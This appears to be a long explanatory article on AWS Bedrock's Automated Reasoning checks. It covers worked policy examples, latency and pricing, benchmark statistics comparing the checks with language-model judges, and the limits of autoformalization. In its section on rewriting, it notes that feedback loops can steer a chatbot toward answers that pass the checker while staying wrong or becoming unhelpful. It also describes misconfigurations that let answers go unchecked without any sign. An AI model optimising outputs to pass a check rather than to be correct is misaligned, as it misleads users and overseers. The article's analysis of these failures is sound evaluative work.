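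A senior with $35.40 asks whether they can visit in the low season, and the chatbot answers that $35.40 is not enough. All three language models translate this exchange the same way, so the confidence is 1.0. The premises are `ageClass = SENIOR`, `isLowSeason = true` and `totalAdmissionFund = 35.4`, and the claim is `isEntryAllowed = false`.

To test the claim, the solver looks for a way to get in. The visitor's choice is whether to buy credits:

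| Step | No credits | 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee, 75% of $50 | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| Fee after the senior discount | $22.50 (40% off) | $28.125 (25% off) |
| Fee with the $10 processing charge | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| Part of the fee paid with credits | $0 | $15 |
| Part of the fee paid in cash | $32.50 | $23.125 |
| Price of the credits | $0 | $9 |
| Total spent before tax | $32.50 | $32.125 |
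| Total spent with 10% tax | $35.75 | $35.3375 |
| Compared with the $35.40 budget | $0.35 too much | About $0.06 to spare |

The chatbot's answer is wrong only for a visitor who buys exactly three packs, or 15 credits. Each pack saves $2 before tax, because the visitor pays $3 for $5 of admission. Two packs would still leave the total at $37.54, and the credits from four packs would exceed half of the $38.125 fee. The answer is right for a visitor who buys no credits, and the question doesn't mention credits, so the finding is Satisfiable.

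The two Anthropic models that approved the chatbot's answer had correctly worked out the price of $35.75. Both also considered credits but rejected them without calculating the total, because the discount would be smaller.

The checker returns one scenario where the claim is true and one where it is false. In the first, the visitor buys no packs of credits, the admission fee is $35.75 and entry is not allowed. In the second, the visitor buys three packs, which gives them 15 credits for $9. They have $23.181 left in cash, so they can pay $38.181 towards a fee of $38.125, and entry is allowed.

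These numbers are confusing at first because the fee looks higher in the scenario where the visitor can afford it. Both scenarios use the variable `finalAdmissionFee`, but 35.75 includes tax and 38.125 does not. In the second scenario, the tax seems to come out of the budget instead. Dividing $35.40 by 1.1 gives about $32.18, and subtracting the $9 spent on credits leaves the $23.18 in cash. A developer who showed these scenarios directly to users would have to explain this.

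The result also depends on how the policy model encodes the written rules. The calculation taxes the money the visitor spends. If the tax applied to the full admission fee instead, the visit with 15 credits would cost $35.94, which is over the budget. The written policy is also unclear about whether a senior can decline the discount. For someone using credits, the discount takes $9.375 off the fee but adds a $10 charge. A senior who declined it would pay $22.50 in cash and $9 for credits, or $34.65 with tax. The solver's arithmetic is exact, but someone at the park would have to decide which reading of the rules is right.

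Once the application has found that credits make the difference, it can prompt the language model to revise the answer. The checker should return Valid for "If you don't buy credits, $35.40 is not enough", because the condition becomes a premise and rules out the counterexample. It should also return Valid for "You can visit if you buy 15 credits", which is much more useful to someone who wants to get into the park. The checker tests only whether a claim follows, so it cannot identify the more useful answer.

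### Deciding what the user sees

Unlike Bedrock's filters for harmful content or forbidden topics, Automated Reasoning checks cannot block an answer, so the customer has to write code that does. That code also has to confirm that the check ran. Customers can submit a finished answer directly to the checker, which AWS recommends because it gives them the most control. They can also attach the guardrail to the request that generates the answer, but then they have to put special tags around the text they want checked. If they forget the tags, the request succeeds and the other safeguards still run, but the automated reasoning check does not. AWS warns that a wrongly configured application can "silently go unvalidated" in this way, and the only sign is a usage counter of zero in the response. An application that blocks only answers marked Invalid would then let every answer through, whereas one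 that shows only answers marked Valid would show none, and someone would soon notice the mistake.

Once the check has run, the application can show the answer, have the language model rewrite it, ask the user a question, or pass the conversation to a person.

**Showing the answer** is the obvious choice after a Valid finding. AWS also mentions showing a Satisfiable answer with a caveat that it may be incomplete. This might be reasonable for a park's opening hours, but less so for a medical guideline, where the missing condition could be an allergy.

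**Rewriting** suits answers that are Invalid or Satisfiable. The application sends the language model its original answer, the translated premises and claims, and the rules that the answer broke. It asks for a version that agrees with the policy or an explanation of what further information is needed. AWS also recommends including the source document or the full set of rules, so that the model can correct one violation without introducing another. The application then checks the new answer and repeats the process if necessary.

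Some answers never pass, so the loop needs a limit, typically two to five rounds. AWS gives two versions of what should happen next. In its table of recommended actions, AWS tells customers to block an answer that is still Invalid and show a fallback message. In its diagram of the loop, the application returns the best answer so far with a warning. Only the first version keeps a failed answer from reaching the user. In the Air Canada case, a warning might have made Moffatt more careful, but he would still have seen the wrong answer.

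**Asking the user** helps when they know the missing fact. If an employee does not mention their hours, for example, the two scenarios differ over `isFullTime`. AWS's sample code gives both scenarios to a language model and asks it to write one to three short questions, such as "Do you work full-time?" After the user replies, the chatbot writes a new answer, and the application checks that too. AWS also publishes a complete sample chatbot, which resumes on its own if the user does not reply within a set time.

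However, a user cannot fix a fault in the policy model. In the Ryanair test, asking the passenger to clarify would not have helped, because two rules conflicted with each other. The application could instead have reported those rules to whoever maintains the policy model.

**Passing the conversation to a person** is the other option An and colleagues suggest when the checker does not approve an answer. They do not count these results as failures, because a support agent can still give the right answer. But a company that uses a chatbot to reduce the number of conversations its agents handle will care how often this happens.

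A company in a regulated industry may later have to justify whichever option it chose. AWS recommends keeping a record of the question and answer, the translated premises and claims, the finding and its rules, any rewritten versions, and what the application did. The record should also include the version of the policy used. Customers can save numbered versions that can't be edited, and continue to work on a separate draft.

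An auditor could rerun the solver on the saved premises, claims and rules and should get the same verdict. Repeating the translation is less reliable because a language model can translate the same text differently on another run, so An and colleagues ran each of their benchmark items three times. An auditor would also have to compare the saved translation with the original conversation, since the proof covers only what the models translated.

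### Time, language and price

An and colleagues report that a check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, because it requires three calls to language models. Each rewritten answer needs another check, so checking would take 15 to 45 seconds for an answer rewritten twice and 30 to 90 seconds for one rewritten five times, not counting the time the chatbot takes to write each version. According to AWS, checks take longer when the policy has more variables.

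The wait is more noticeable because the checker needs the complete answer. Many chatbots display text as they generate it, so users can start reading almost immediately. Automated Reasoning checks do not support this streaming, so an application that blocks wrong answers has to hold back the whole answer until the check is finished.

At least one customer has a much shorter response time. First Education & Technology Group, which runs an AI learning system for students, cut it from 8–13 seconds to 1.5 seconds, according to *How Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock transform generative AI compliance*, an AWS article of April 2026 republished by the Hong Kong college HKU SPACE. The consultancy PwC built the system around only ten formal rules, so a policy with hundreds of rules and variables may well take longer. A delay of 1.5 seconds would be tolerable in a customer-service chat,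 but 15 seconds for every reply might not be.

The checker supports only American English. AWS offers the service in Paris and Frankfurt, but a company there cannot use it to check answers in French or German. The company could use software to translate the conversation into English first, but this would add another step that could change the meaning.

The price of a check is low. As of August 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* price page listed it at $0.17 per 1,000 text units for each policy applied. A text unit is up to 1,000 characters, and AWS rounds longer texts up to the next whole unit. Customers also pay for ambiguous results and for each new check after a rewrite. For comparison, AWS charged $0.15 per 1,000 text units for its harmful-content filter.

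AWS gives the example of a healthcare company that checks 5,000 treatment suggestions a month against medical guidelines. Each case has a patient summary of 500 characters, an assessment of 2,000 and a recommendation of 4,500, which count as 1, 2 and 5 text units. The company therefore uses 40,000 units a month, which cost $6.80 at $0.17 per 1,000 units.

Checking a question and answer that fit into one text unit costs $0.00017, or $170 for a million such exchanges. The several person-hours that An and colleagues spent correcting the Ryanair policy would probably cost a company more than that. Most customers will therefore probably spend the most on building and maintaining the policy model and on staff to handle the answers that the checker does not approve.

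## What the published tests show

Staff have more answers to handle when the checker fails to approve correct ones, and customers face more risk when it approves wrong ones. AWS's advertising covers both kinds of error with a single figure, "up to 99%".

### Where the 99% comes from

When AWS launched the service in August 2025, it promised "up to 99% verification accuracy" but did not define accuracy or name a test. In a product notice that same day, AWS described the figure as accuracy "at detecting correct responses", which sounds like recall. Byron Cook, an Amazon vice president whose team works on automated reasoning, repeated the number in *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI* (All Things Distributed, 2026), also without naming a test.

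In an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution (*The Great Security Update*), Cook said that if several translations of an answer agree, the system has probably understood it correctly: "That's why we're 99%, not 100%." His explanation doesn't cover how the 99% was measured. AWS's technical documentation has no accuracy figure.

In June 2026, AWS named a test in a post for start-ups, *Prove It, Part 2*. Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues wrote that they had benchmarked the system on ConditionalQA, a dataset from Carnegie Mellon University, and that more than 99% of its Valid findings were correct. They referred readers to a paper for the method. The ARc paper, which Stefano Buliani also co-wrote, uses the same dataset, but by its counts 94.4% of Valid findings were correct. The measure that exceeds 99% in the ARc paper is soundness, as Amazon defines it.

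The first version of the ARc paper appeared in November 2025, three months after the launch, so the original claim may come from an earlier test that AWS has not published.

### The benchmark

ConditionalQA contains questions whose answers are correct only under certain conditions, so it suits policy checks. An and colleagues started with 391 questions about 59 documents. People had written answers to 377 of them and marked the other 14 as unanswerable from the document.

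The researchers used the 377 human answers as correct examples and mechanically altered some of them to produce wrong ones. For example, if the correct answer is "Yes, if you work full-time and have more than 12 months of service", changing "yes" to "no" makes it Invalid. Leaving out the months of service makes it Satisfiable, because the answer now depends on a condition it doesn't mention.

| Expected finding | Number | Source of the answer |
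|---|---|---|
| Valid | 377 | Original answer with its conditions |
| Invalid | 112 | Answer reversed, or given the wrong conditions |
| Satisfiable | 56 | Necessary conditions removed |
| Impossible | 4 | Contradictory answers merged |
| NoTranslations | 14 | Question that the document does not answer |

An and colleagues acknowledge that these alterations may not resemble the mistakes language models make in practice. A chatbot might confuse two similar benefits or misread a table, and this test does not measure how often ARc would detect such errors.

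The software generated all the policy models, and nobody corrected them. Customers who correct theirs might get better results, as in the Ryanair study.

The researchers checked each of the 563 pairs three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions. The three decisions on each pair are not independent, because if the checker wrongly approves an answer once, it may well do so again on the next run.

The test also scores only whether the finding was Valid. A wrong answer for which ARc returned TranslationAmbiguous therefore counted as a correct refusal, even though ARc had not found the mistake. The results do not show how often ARc returns Invalid for a wrong answer, which a company that blocks only Invalid answers would need to know.

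### Four scores from the same counts

In the strictest setting, all three translations have to agree. An and colleagues report these results:

| | Correct answers | Other answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 169 | 10 | 179 |
| Not approved | 962 | 548 | 1,510 |
| Total | 1,131 | 558 | 1,689 |

The same four counts can make the checker look excellent or poor:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
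|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 1 − 10 / 1,689 | 99.4% |
| Precision | 169 / 179 | 94.4% |
| Recall | 169 / 1,131 | 14.9% |
| Accuracy | (169 + 548) / 1,689 | 42.5% (42.4% in the paper) |

Precision matters most to someone reading an approved answer, and about one approval in 18 was wrong. Soundness looks much better because it divides the same ten mistakes by all 1,689 decisions, including the 1,510 answers the checker did not approve. Accuracy, in the usual statistical sense, is lower than the 67% that a program would get by approving everything.

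A checker that approved nothing would have 100% soundness and 0% recall. An and colleagues acknowledge that a system can raise its soundness by abstaining, so they also report recall.

ARc did much better than a checker that abstains at random. If its 179 approvals had been chosen at random, about 59 would have been wrong, and soundness would have been 96.5%. Ten were wrong, which gives a soundness of 99.4%, so the approvals do carry information. But 99.4% is less impressive than it sounds, because a random checker that approves one answer in ten already scores above 96%.

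### Judges and *LINC*

An and colleagues also tested language-model judges on the same answers. The main judge was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, used alone, with extra time to reason, or in a panel of three that had to agree. They also gave the model the prompts from FACTS Grounding, an existing method for checking whether a document supports an answer. The table shows some of the results.

| Method | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Other answers approved (of 558) | Soundness | Precision | Recall |
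|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 94.4% | 14.9% |
| ARc, two of three agree | 191 | 14 | 99.2% | 93.2% | 16.9% |
| ARc, single translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 92.2% | 28.0% |
| Panel of three judges | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 92.4% | 32.4% |
| One judge | 400 | 35 | 97.9% | 92.0% | 35.4% |
| One judge with extended reasoning | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 92.7% | 55.0% |
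| FACTS Grounding, checking each passage | 798 | 85 | 95.0% | 90.4% | 70.6% |
| *LINC* | 75 | 1 | 99.9% | 98.7% | 6.6% |

The panel of judges wrongly approved three times as many answers as ARc, but it also approved more than twice as many correct ones, so its precision was only two percentage points lower. With 179 approvals from ARc and 396 from the panel, chance could easily explain that gap, even if every run were independent. The test therefore gives little reason to trust a Valid finding from ARc more than an approval from the panel.

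A fairer comparison would make the judges stricter until they approved as few answers as ARc, and then count their mistakes. An and colleagues did not make the judges that strict. The judge's instructions also had a large effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 approved about twice as many correct answers with the FACTS Grounding prompts as with An and colleagues' own prompt, which instructs the judge to look for conditions, exceptions and edge cases that the answer omits.

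The agreement requirement accounts for much of ARc's low recall. Requiring three translations to agree, instead of relying on one, removed 17 of the 27 wrong approvals but also 148 of the 317 correct ones. Accepting agreement between two of the three recovered only 22 of those 148.

Some of ARc's caution may also come from the rules it extracts. In another experiment, on a slightly smaller set of 1,566 decisions, An and colleagues gave the panel these rules in place of the original document. The panel used no solver, but its wrong approvals fell from 26 to 18 and its correct approvals fell from 304 to 259. When it had both the rules and the document, it approved more correct answers and more wrong ones.

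*LINC* had the highest soundness and precision of all the methods, with one wrong approval in 76. But it could not formalise the text in 696 of the 1,689 decisions, whereas ARc failed to do so in five. An and colleagues ranked the methods with at least 99% soundness by recall. Only ARc and *LINC* qualified, and ARc came first because its recall was higher.

Using formal logic does not guarantee a low error rate. Proof of Thought, another system in the comparison that translates text into logic, approved 189 of the 558 answers it should have refused. A solver can prove the wrong statement if the translation is wrong.

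### What changes when the chatbot is usually right

In the benchmark, 33% of the answers should not be approved. A company would be unlikely to release a chatbot that was wrong so often. If *e* is the share of answers that are wrong, *r* is recall and *f* is the share of wrong answers that the checker approves, then

soundness = 1 − *e* × *f*

precision = (1 − *e*) × *r* / ((1 − *e*) × *r* + *e* × *f*)

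For ARc in the strictest setting, *r* is 14.9% and *f* is 1.8%. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers and 5% of them are wrong. If each method kept the same *r* and *f* as on the benchmark, the results would be as follows:

| Method | Correct answers approved (of 9,500) | Wrong answers approved (of 500) | Soundness | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, three translations agree | 1,420 | 9 | 99.9% | 99.4% |
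| Panel of three judges | 3,074 | 27 | 99.7% | 99.1% |
| One judge with extended reasoning | 5,225 | 44 | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| FACTS Grounding, checking each passage | 6,703 | 76 | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| No checker | 9,500 | 500 | 95.0% | 95.0% |

All four checkers now meet Amazon's 99% threshold. A checker could approve about 3% of the wrong answers on the benchmark and still pass, but with this chatbot it could approve 20% of them. If the chatbot were wrong only 1% of the time, the company could reach 99% soundness without checking any answers.

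If the chatbot is right 95% of the time before checking, more than 99% of ARc's Valid findings would be correct, which is also what Buliani and colleagues claimed for the benchmark. The real figures could be worse than the table suggests, because a good chatbot's few mistakes may be subtler than a "yes" turned into a "no".

### Is low recall acceptable?

An and colleagues considered precision as their main measure but chose soundness because of feedback from customers. These customers run chatbots with thousands of conversations a day, and they reasonably want to know how likely any given request is to end in a wrong approval. For the chatbot above, soundness gives an estimate of nine wrong approvals per 10,000 answers.

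Soundness is less useful for choosing between checkers, because a checker can raise its score by approving fewer answers. It also doesn't show how far staff can rely on an approval. A reviewer deciding whether to skip the answers ARc marks Valid needs to know what share of them are wrong, which was 5.6% on the benchmark. An and colleagues instead cite ARc's soundness score when they argue that its approvals are reliable enough for staff to check fewer answers.

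Their argument for accepting low recall is stronger. In a regulated industry, wrongly telling customers that they qualify for a loan at 0% interest could do a lot of harm, whereas failing to approve a correct answer only delays it.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on what each outcome costs. For 10,000 answers from the chatbot above, ARc would approve 35 fewer wrong answers than the judge with extended reasoning, but it would leave 3,840 more answers unapproved. Buliani and colleagues estimate that a reviewer costs $40 an hour and can check 50 answers an hour, or 80 cents per answer. If a person reviewed everything left unapproved, ARc would be the better choice only if a wrong approval cost the company more than about $88. Moffatt's award against Air Canada was $812.02, but most wrong answers do not end in a tribunal case. A wrong approval could easily cost a lender more than $88, though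 one about a park's opening hours would probably cost much less.

The same calculation makes AWS's cost comparison look optimistic. Buliani and colleagues put the monthly cost of reviewing 100,000 conversations at $80,000 for people and $13.60 for automated checks. If 5% of the answers were wrong and ARc performed as it did on the benchmark, it would leave about 85,700 answers unapproved. Having people review those would cost around $68,600, so the company would save about $11,400 a month rather than almost $80,000. A corrected policy model and automatic rewriting could increase the savings.

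A company could also use unapproved findings more selectively. *Prove What You Can* (2026) describes a system that splits an argument into steps and tries to prove each one. If a proof fails, the system leaves out that step but does not count it against the answer. The share of steps it proves predicts how reliable the answer is. A company using ARc could similarly review Invalid answers first and treat TranslationAmbiguous results as a lack of information.

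### Rewriting until the checker approves

An and colleagues tested whether ARc's feedback could help a language model revise its answers. They used customer-facing policies from six businesses, and people had corrected the formal versions of these policies before the test. The share of answers that were Valid rose from 9% at the start to 46% after three rounds of rewriting.

The success rate after up to five rounds depended on what was wrong at the start:

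| First finding | Answers that became Valid | Average rounds for those that did |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 83.3% | 2.40 |
| Satisfiable | 68.8% | 1.45 |
| NoTranslations | 40.0% | 2.33 |
| TranslationAmbiguous | 24.6% | 1.71 |
| Impossible | 0% | – |

Most of the improvement came from Satisfiable answers, because the language model could use ARc's two scenarios to add the missing condition. Rewriting is less useful when the policy model lacks a variable or has two that overlap. None of the Impossible answers became Valid, which makes sense if the rules themselves conflict.

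Progress was slower on the benchmark, where nobody had corrected the policy models. The share of Valid answers rose from 10.5% (55 answers) to 19.2% after three rounds and 23.6% (123 answers) after ten. The two experiments used different policies and questions, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap between them is due to human correction.

Both experiments have the same weakness, which is that ARc provides the feedback for each rewrite and also checks the result. A rise in Valid findings shows that more answers pass the check, but those answers may still be wrong. Repeated checks also create more chances for a wrong answer to be approved. On the benchmark, ARc approved 1.8% of wrong answers per check. If an answer stayed wrong through ten rewrites, and the checker's mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one approval in 11 checks would be about 18%. Mistakes on similar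 versions are probably related, which would lower this figure, but the feedback steers each version towards what the checker accepts, which could raise it.

An answer can also pass by becoming less useful. "You can have a refund if you meet all the conditions" may be correct, but it does not help a passenger who wants to know whether they qualify. Neither experiment measured whether the revised answers were still helpful.

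An and colleagues partly addressed the problem by repeating the benchmark experiment with other checkers and having them assess each other's final answers. They report the results as soundness and conclude that ARc did best. But ARc also approved far fewer answers than the others. Their published percentages make it possible to work out how many of the approved answers a second checker also accepted:

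| Checker that gave the feedback | Approved before rewriting | Approved after ten rounds | Of those, accepted by the panel of judges | Of those, accepted by FACTS Grounding | Unanswerable questions approved (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc | 10.5% | 23.6% | 57% | 74% | 1 |
| Panel of three judges | 23.8% | 77.6% | – | 89% | 9 |
| One judge (Claude Sonnet 3.7) | 42.0% | 99.8% | 56% | 81% | 14 |
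| FACTS Grounding, checking each passage | 38.7% | 100% | 54% | – | 14 |

ARc no longer has an advantage by this measure. The panel accepted about the same share of approved answers from every method, and FACTS Grounding accepted a smaller share from ARc than from the judges. The judges make mistakes too, so these results are not error rates. Judges based on similar models may also agree with one another more often than with ARc. Still, the results do not show that an answer approved by ARc after rewriting is more likely to be correct.

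The 14 unanswerable questions provide a better check because people had decided that the documents did not answer them. ARc ended up approving an answer to only one, while the single judge and FACTS Grounding approved answers to all 14. ARc was clearly more cautious, but a checker that approved 23.6% of answers at random would approve about three of the 14 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. With so few questions, the result is weak evidence that ARc can recognise an unanswerable one. A stronger experiment would have people compare several hundred rewritten answers with the source documents.

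### VERAFI and financial questions

Two AWS researchers, Akinfaderin and Subramanian (2026), used ARc's formal rules differently in *VERAFI*, a system that answers questions about company accounts. It searches regulatory filings for relevant passages and gives them to an AI agent with a calculator, a programming tool and web search. The agent's prompt also includes rules from a set of more than 80 that ARc's translation software produced, such as the formula for a company's return on assets.

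The researchers tested the system on filings from American Water Works, AMD, American Express and Boeing. Searching the filings and answering without tools gave a factual correctness score of 52.4%. Adding the agent and its tools raised the score by 38 points to 90.4%, and adding the rules raised it by another 4.3 points to 94.7%.

The agent receives the rules as guidance it does not have to follow, and no solver checks its answers, so the experiment does not measure how well ARc screens answers. The agent's two prompts also differ in other ways. For example, only the prompt with the rules includes a request for a "clear, concise" analysis. Another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, graded the answers.

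The test also appears to be very small. Akinfaderin and Subramanian do not give the number of questions, but all their scores for how often the search found the right passages are multiples of 1/21, which suggests there were 21 questions. A gain of 4.3 points would then be about one more correct answer.

### Outside tests and newer models

No one appears to have independently measured ARc's error rate. An infrastructure architect at KINTO Technologies who writes as YOU describes trying the service in *The Secret to Achieving 99% Accuracy in Generative AI* (2025). The software took 5 to 10 minutes to turn a sample medical document from AWS into a policy model with 60 variables. The architect then ran a few tests, which gave the expected findings. The article repeats AWS's accuracy figure and reports no measurement of its own.

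No published test seems to compare ARc with the language models of late 2026. The strongest judge An and colleagues report on, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025. Newer models would probably make better judges, but they could also improve ARc's translations, so it is hard to predict which method would gain more.

*SafePyramid* (2026) tested ten leading language models and five specialised ones as judges applying written safety policies. The models were far from reliable, especially when one rule depended on another, though having them evaluate each rule separately helped. A solver should have an advantage with rules that depend on each other, provided that the translation into formal logic is right.

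Small judges can also do fairly well on policies they receive only at run time. *AdaGuard* (2026) reports an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 88.2 for a model with four billion parameters, close to the 88.8 of a much larger one. ARc scored 25.8 on its own benchmark. The two tests use different data and average the scores differently, so *AdaGuard* would not necessarily beat ARc on the same policies.

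The position paper *Position* (2026) argues that even strong learned judges accept too many wrong answers for uses that tolerate less than 1% of violations. It recommends a formal checker as the final gate, including in systems where a language model does the translation. ARc has such a checker but still approved 1.8% of the wrong answers on its benchmark.

Other researchers have found advantages in combining language models with logic. *NeSy-RAG* (2026) reached 61.1% accuracy on ShARC, a set of questions about written rules, and beat two systems that relied on language models alone. Those systems used small models, gpt-oss:20b and gpt-5-mini, so the comparison does not show how the approach would fare against the best models.

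An outside test of ARc would be cheap to run. An and colleagues have not released their altered version of ConditionalQA, but the original questions are available and the paper describes the alterations. The 59 documents would fit within the limit of 100 policies per account if each document were short enough for a single policy. If each question and its answer fit in one text unit, all 1,689 checks would cost about 29 cents. Most of the work would be writing realistic wrong answers and having people label them.

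## Errors the solver cannot detect

On An and colleagues' benchmark, ARc made ten wrong approvals even though all three translations agreed each time. The solver may have made no logical error in any of them. It proves that a claim follows from the formulas it is given, but it has no access to the customer or the written policy, so it cannot detect that the formulas misdescribe them.

### What a Valid finding depends on

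Suppose a shop gives refunds within 30 days of purchase, except on sale items. A customer asks about a kettle, the chatbot answers that they can have a refund, and the check returns Valid. The answer is right only if five conditions hold:

| Condition | How it could fail | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| The rules match the written policy | The software missed the exception for sale items, and the kettle was in a sale | Someone who compares the rules with the policy |
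| The translation matches the conversation | The customer wrote that the kettle arrived 20 days ago, and the models recorded 20 days since purchase | Someone who compares the translation with the conversation |
| The translation leaves out nothing important | The customer mentioned buying the kettle from a neighbour, and the policy model has no variable for this | Someone who reads the untranslated passages |
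| The customer's facts are true | The customer bought the kettle 40 days ago but remembers it as 20 | Someone with the sales records |
| The written policy is right | The shop cut the period to 14 days last month and forgot to update the document | The manager responsible for refunds |

AWS illustrates the problem of untranslated text with a student who writes, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy model has a variable for having a doctor's note but none for whether the note is genuine, the check may return Valid because the translation omits the word "fake". The solver's inference is correct, since the policy allows a student with a doctor's note to submit homework late.

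According to AWS, the checker will "likely" list the fake note as an untranslated premise, and a NoTranslations finding accompanies any result with untranslated parts. This helps only if the application takes that information into account. An application that treated NoTranslations as less serious than Valid, as AWS's sample code does, would accept the student's excuse. Language models also produce the list, and they can report a passage only if they identify it as relevant.

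The school could add a variable for whether the note is genuine, but an honest student who mentions only "a doctor's note" would then get a Satisfiable finding. Another student might have a genuine note about someone else. Schools don't usually write down that a note must be genuine and about the student, because human readers assume it.

An answer can also be wrong because it relies on a false fact, even when the translation is perfect. A Valid finding has the form "if the customer bought the kettle 20 days ago, they can have a refund". That is enough for a chatbot that only gives information, especially if its answer repeats the condition. A system that pays refunds automatically should take the purchase date from the sales records.

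If Air Canada had formalised a page with the wrong rule, the check would have returned Valid for the chatbot's answer to Moffatt, along with a proof.

The ten wrong approvals on An and colleagues' benchmark probably came from bad rules or bad translations, because people wrote the correct answers from the documents. The counts alone don't show how many came from each.

### When the models agree on a mistake

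ARc requires several models to agree on a translation because a sentence usually has many wrong translations and few right ones. Two models that make unrelated errors will rarely produce the same wrong formula, so agreement is good evidence that neither made an error.

The evidence is weaker when a vague variable description, or a habit learned from similar training data, misleads all the models at once. Suppose that a share *s* of texts misleads every model in the same way, and that each model independently misreads a share *p* of the rest. The chance that all *k* models are wrong is then

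*s* + (1 − *s*) × *p*ᵏ

If *s* is 2% and *p* is 10%, a single model is wrong 11.8% of the time and three models are all wrong 2.1% of the time. Ten models would only lower this to 2.0%, because adding models doesn't prevent errors on the texts that mislead all of them.

*Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) gives an example in which the most common translation was wrong. The rule required logging for all methods of a "stage", a deployed version of an interface that receives requests from other programs. A language model wrote ten formulas for it, which fell into four groups with different meanings. The largest group, with four formulas, accepted a stage with no methods, since "all methods have logging" is trivially true of it. The intended reading rejected such a stage, and only three formulas expressed it.

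ARc would probably have returned TranslationAmbiguous here. If three formulas had all agreed, they would have been four times as likely to be wrong as right. There are 120 ways to pick three of the ten formulas. In four of them, all three come from the largest group, which has the wrong meaning, and in only one do all three have the intended meaning.

### Translating there and back

Another way to test a formula is to translate it back into English. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) have a language model turn a legal rule into a formula, the formula into English, and that English into a second formula. Each step is a separate request, so the model has no access to the original rule when it writes the second formula. An SMT solver then searches for a case in which one formula is true and the other false. If there is none,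 the two are equivalent.

If the solver finds a difference, at least one step changed the meaning. A language model compares the four texts and identifies the earliest step that went wrong. The software redoes that step using the model's explanation, then repeats any later steps. It repairs each rule at most three times.

The researchers tried this on 150 traffic rules and 77 hunting and fishing rules from Texas law. They compared it with starting the whole process again, also up to three times:

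| Rules | Model | Equivalent at first | After starting again | After targeted repair | After targeted repair, with Claude finding the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 64.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 84.7% | 82.7% | 90.7% |
| Wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 81.8% | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 85.5% | 78.9% | 94.7% |

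GPT-5.2 did worse with targeted repair because it nearly always identified the first step as the error. This was mostly because the researchers had instructed it to examine the steps in order and stop at the first error. When they asked it to consider all the steps together, it picked the first one in 9% of traffic cases instead of 84%.

These percentages do not measure how many formulas are right. Only a repair to the first step changes the original formula, and about three-quarters of Claude's diagnoses on the traffic rules placed the error in one of the other two steps. Much of the improvement therefore came from removing false alarms.

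One of the researchers also read 25 of Claude's formulas without seeing the solver's verdicts. Of the 14 that had passed the check, 13 captured the rule's meaning, compared with 8 of the 11 that had failed. The other four had a detail wrong, such as a numerical limit. If passing made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the expected direction about a fifth of the time.

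A larger but cruder test supports the same conclusion. A small language model compared each original rule with the English version made from its formula. Before any repair, it rated the two versions as unrelated or contradictory for 15% of the rules that passed the check and 24% of those that failed. After targeted repair, the figures were 15% and 31%. Passing the check is therefore a useful sign that a formula matches its rule, and repair did not make that sign noticeably less reliable. But the small model makes mistakes on legal text, so the 15% does not measure how many passing rules have wrong formulas.

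The main weakness is that the check can miss a condition left out of the first formula. Suppose a shop gives refunds within 30 days to customers with a receipt, and the first formula leaves out the receipt. The English version made from that formula will omit it too, and so will the second formula. The two formulas are equivalent, so the check passes. A person who compared the two English versions would probably notice the missing receipt. The structured English that ARc produces from fixed templates allows the same comparison without another language model.

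Amrollahi and colleagues also check each rule separately. Their method could approve both conflicting Ryanair rules, since each was a fair translation of its own passage.

### Rules that have no single correct formula

Some rules are too vague to have a single correct formula. A shop that offers "refunds within about a month" may never have decided what happens on day 33. Acar and Goldweber, working at AWS, look for two formulas in such cases.

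One is safe to enforce, which means that anything that satisfies the formula also satisfies the written rule. The other is safe to rely on, which means that anything that satisfies the written rule also satisfies the formula. Suppose a language model proposes four readings of "about a month", where *d* is the number of days since purchase:

*d* ≤ 28, *d* ≤ 31, *d* ≤ 45, *d* ≤ 60

Each reading entails the next, because anything bought in the last 28 days was also bought in the last 31. A solver can work out this order, which Acar and Goldweber call an entailment graph, without any information about what the shop meant. A language model then answers questions about the gaps between neighbouring readings:

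- Starting from the strictest reading, are purchases made 29 to 31 days ago certainly within about a month? If the model answers yes, the search moves on to *d* ≤ 31.
- Are purchases made 32 to 45 days ago certainly within about a month? If the model answers no, the search stops, and *d* ≤ 31 is the formula to enforce.
- Starting from the loosest reading, does "about a month" rule out 46 to 60 days? If so, the search moves on to *d* ≤ 45.
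- Does it rule out 32 to 45 days? If not, the search stops, and *d* ≤ 45 is the formula to rely on.

The cases in between satisfy

(*d* ≤ 45) ∧ ¬(*d* ≤ 31)

Acar and Goldweber call this the ambiguity residue. Here it covers purchases made 32 to 45 days ago, so the shop knows exactly which cases it still has to decide. Until it decides, its chatbot could promise refunds up to day 31, refuse them after day 45 and pass everything in between to staff. With only one formula, the chatbot would have to give a definite answer on day 33.

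The researchers tested the method on 64 safety rules for configuring AWS's cloud services. For 44 of them, all the candidate formulas had the same meaning. An expert judged the choices for the other 20, and the researchers deployed test configurations on AWS to confirm what each rule allowed:

| How the software chose a formula | Matched the expert's | Safe but possibly too strict | Too permissive | Rejected every formula |
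|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment graph | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A language model picked the most consistent formula | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Largest group of equivalent formulas | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| A language model judged each formula separately | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The method in the last row used the same model as the entailment graph, so the improvement came from asking about the gaps. Deciding whether day 40 is "about a month" seems easier than deciding whether a whole formula captures a sentence's meaning.

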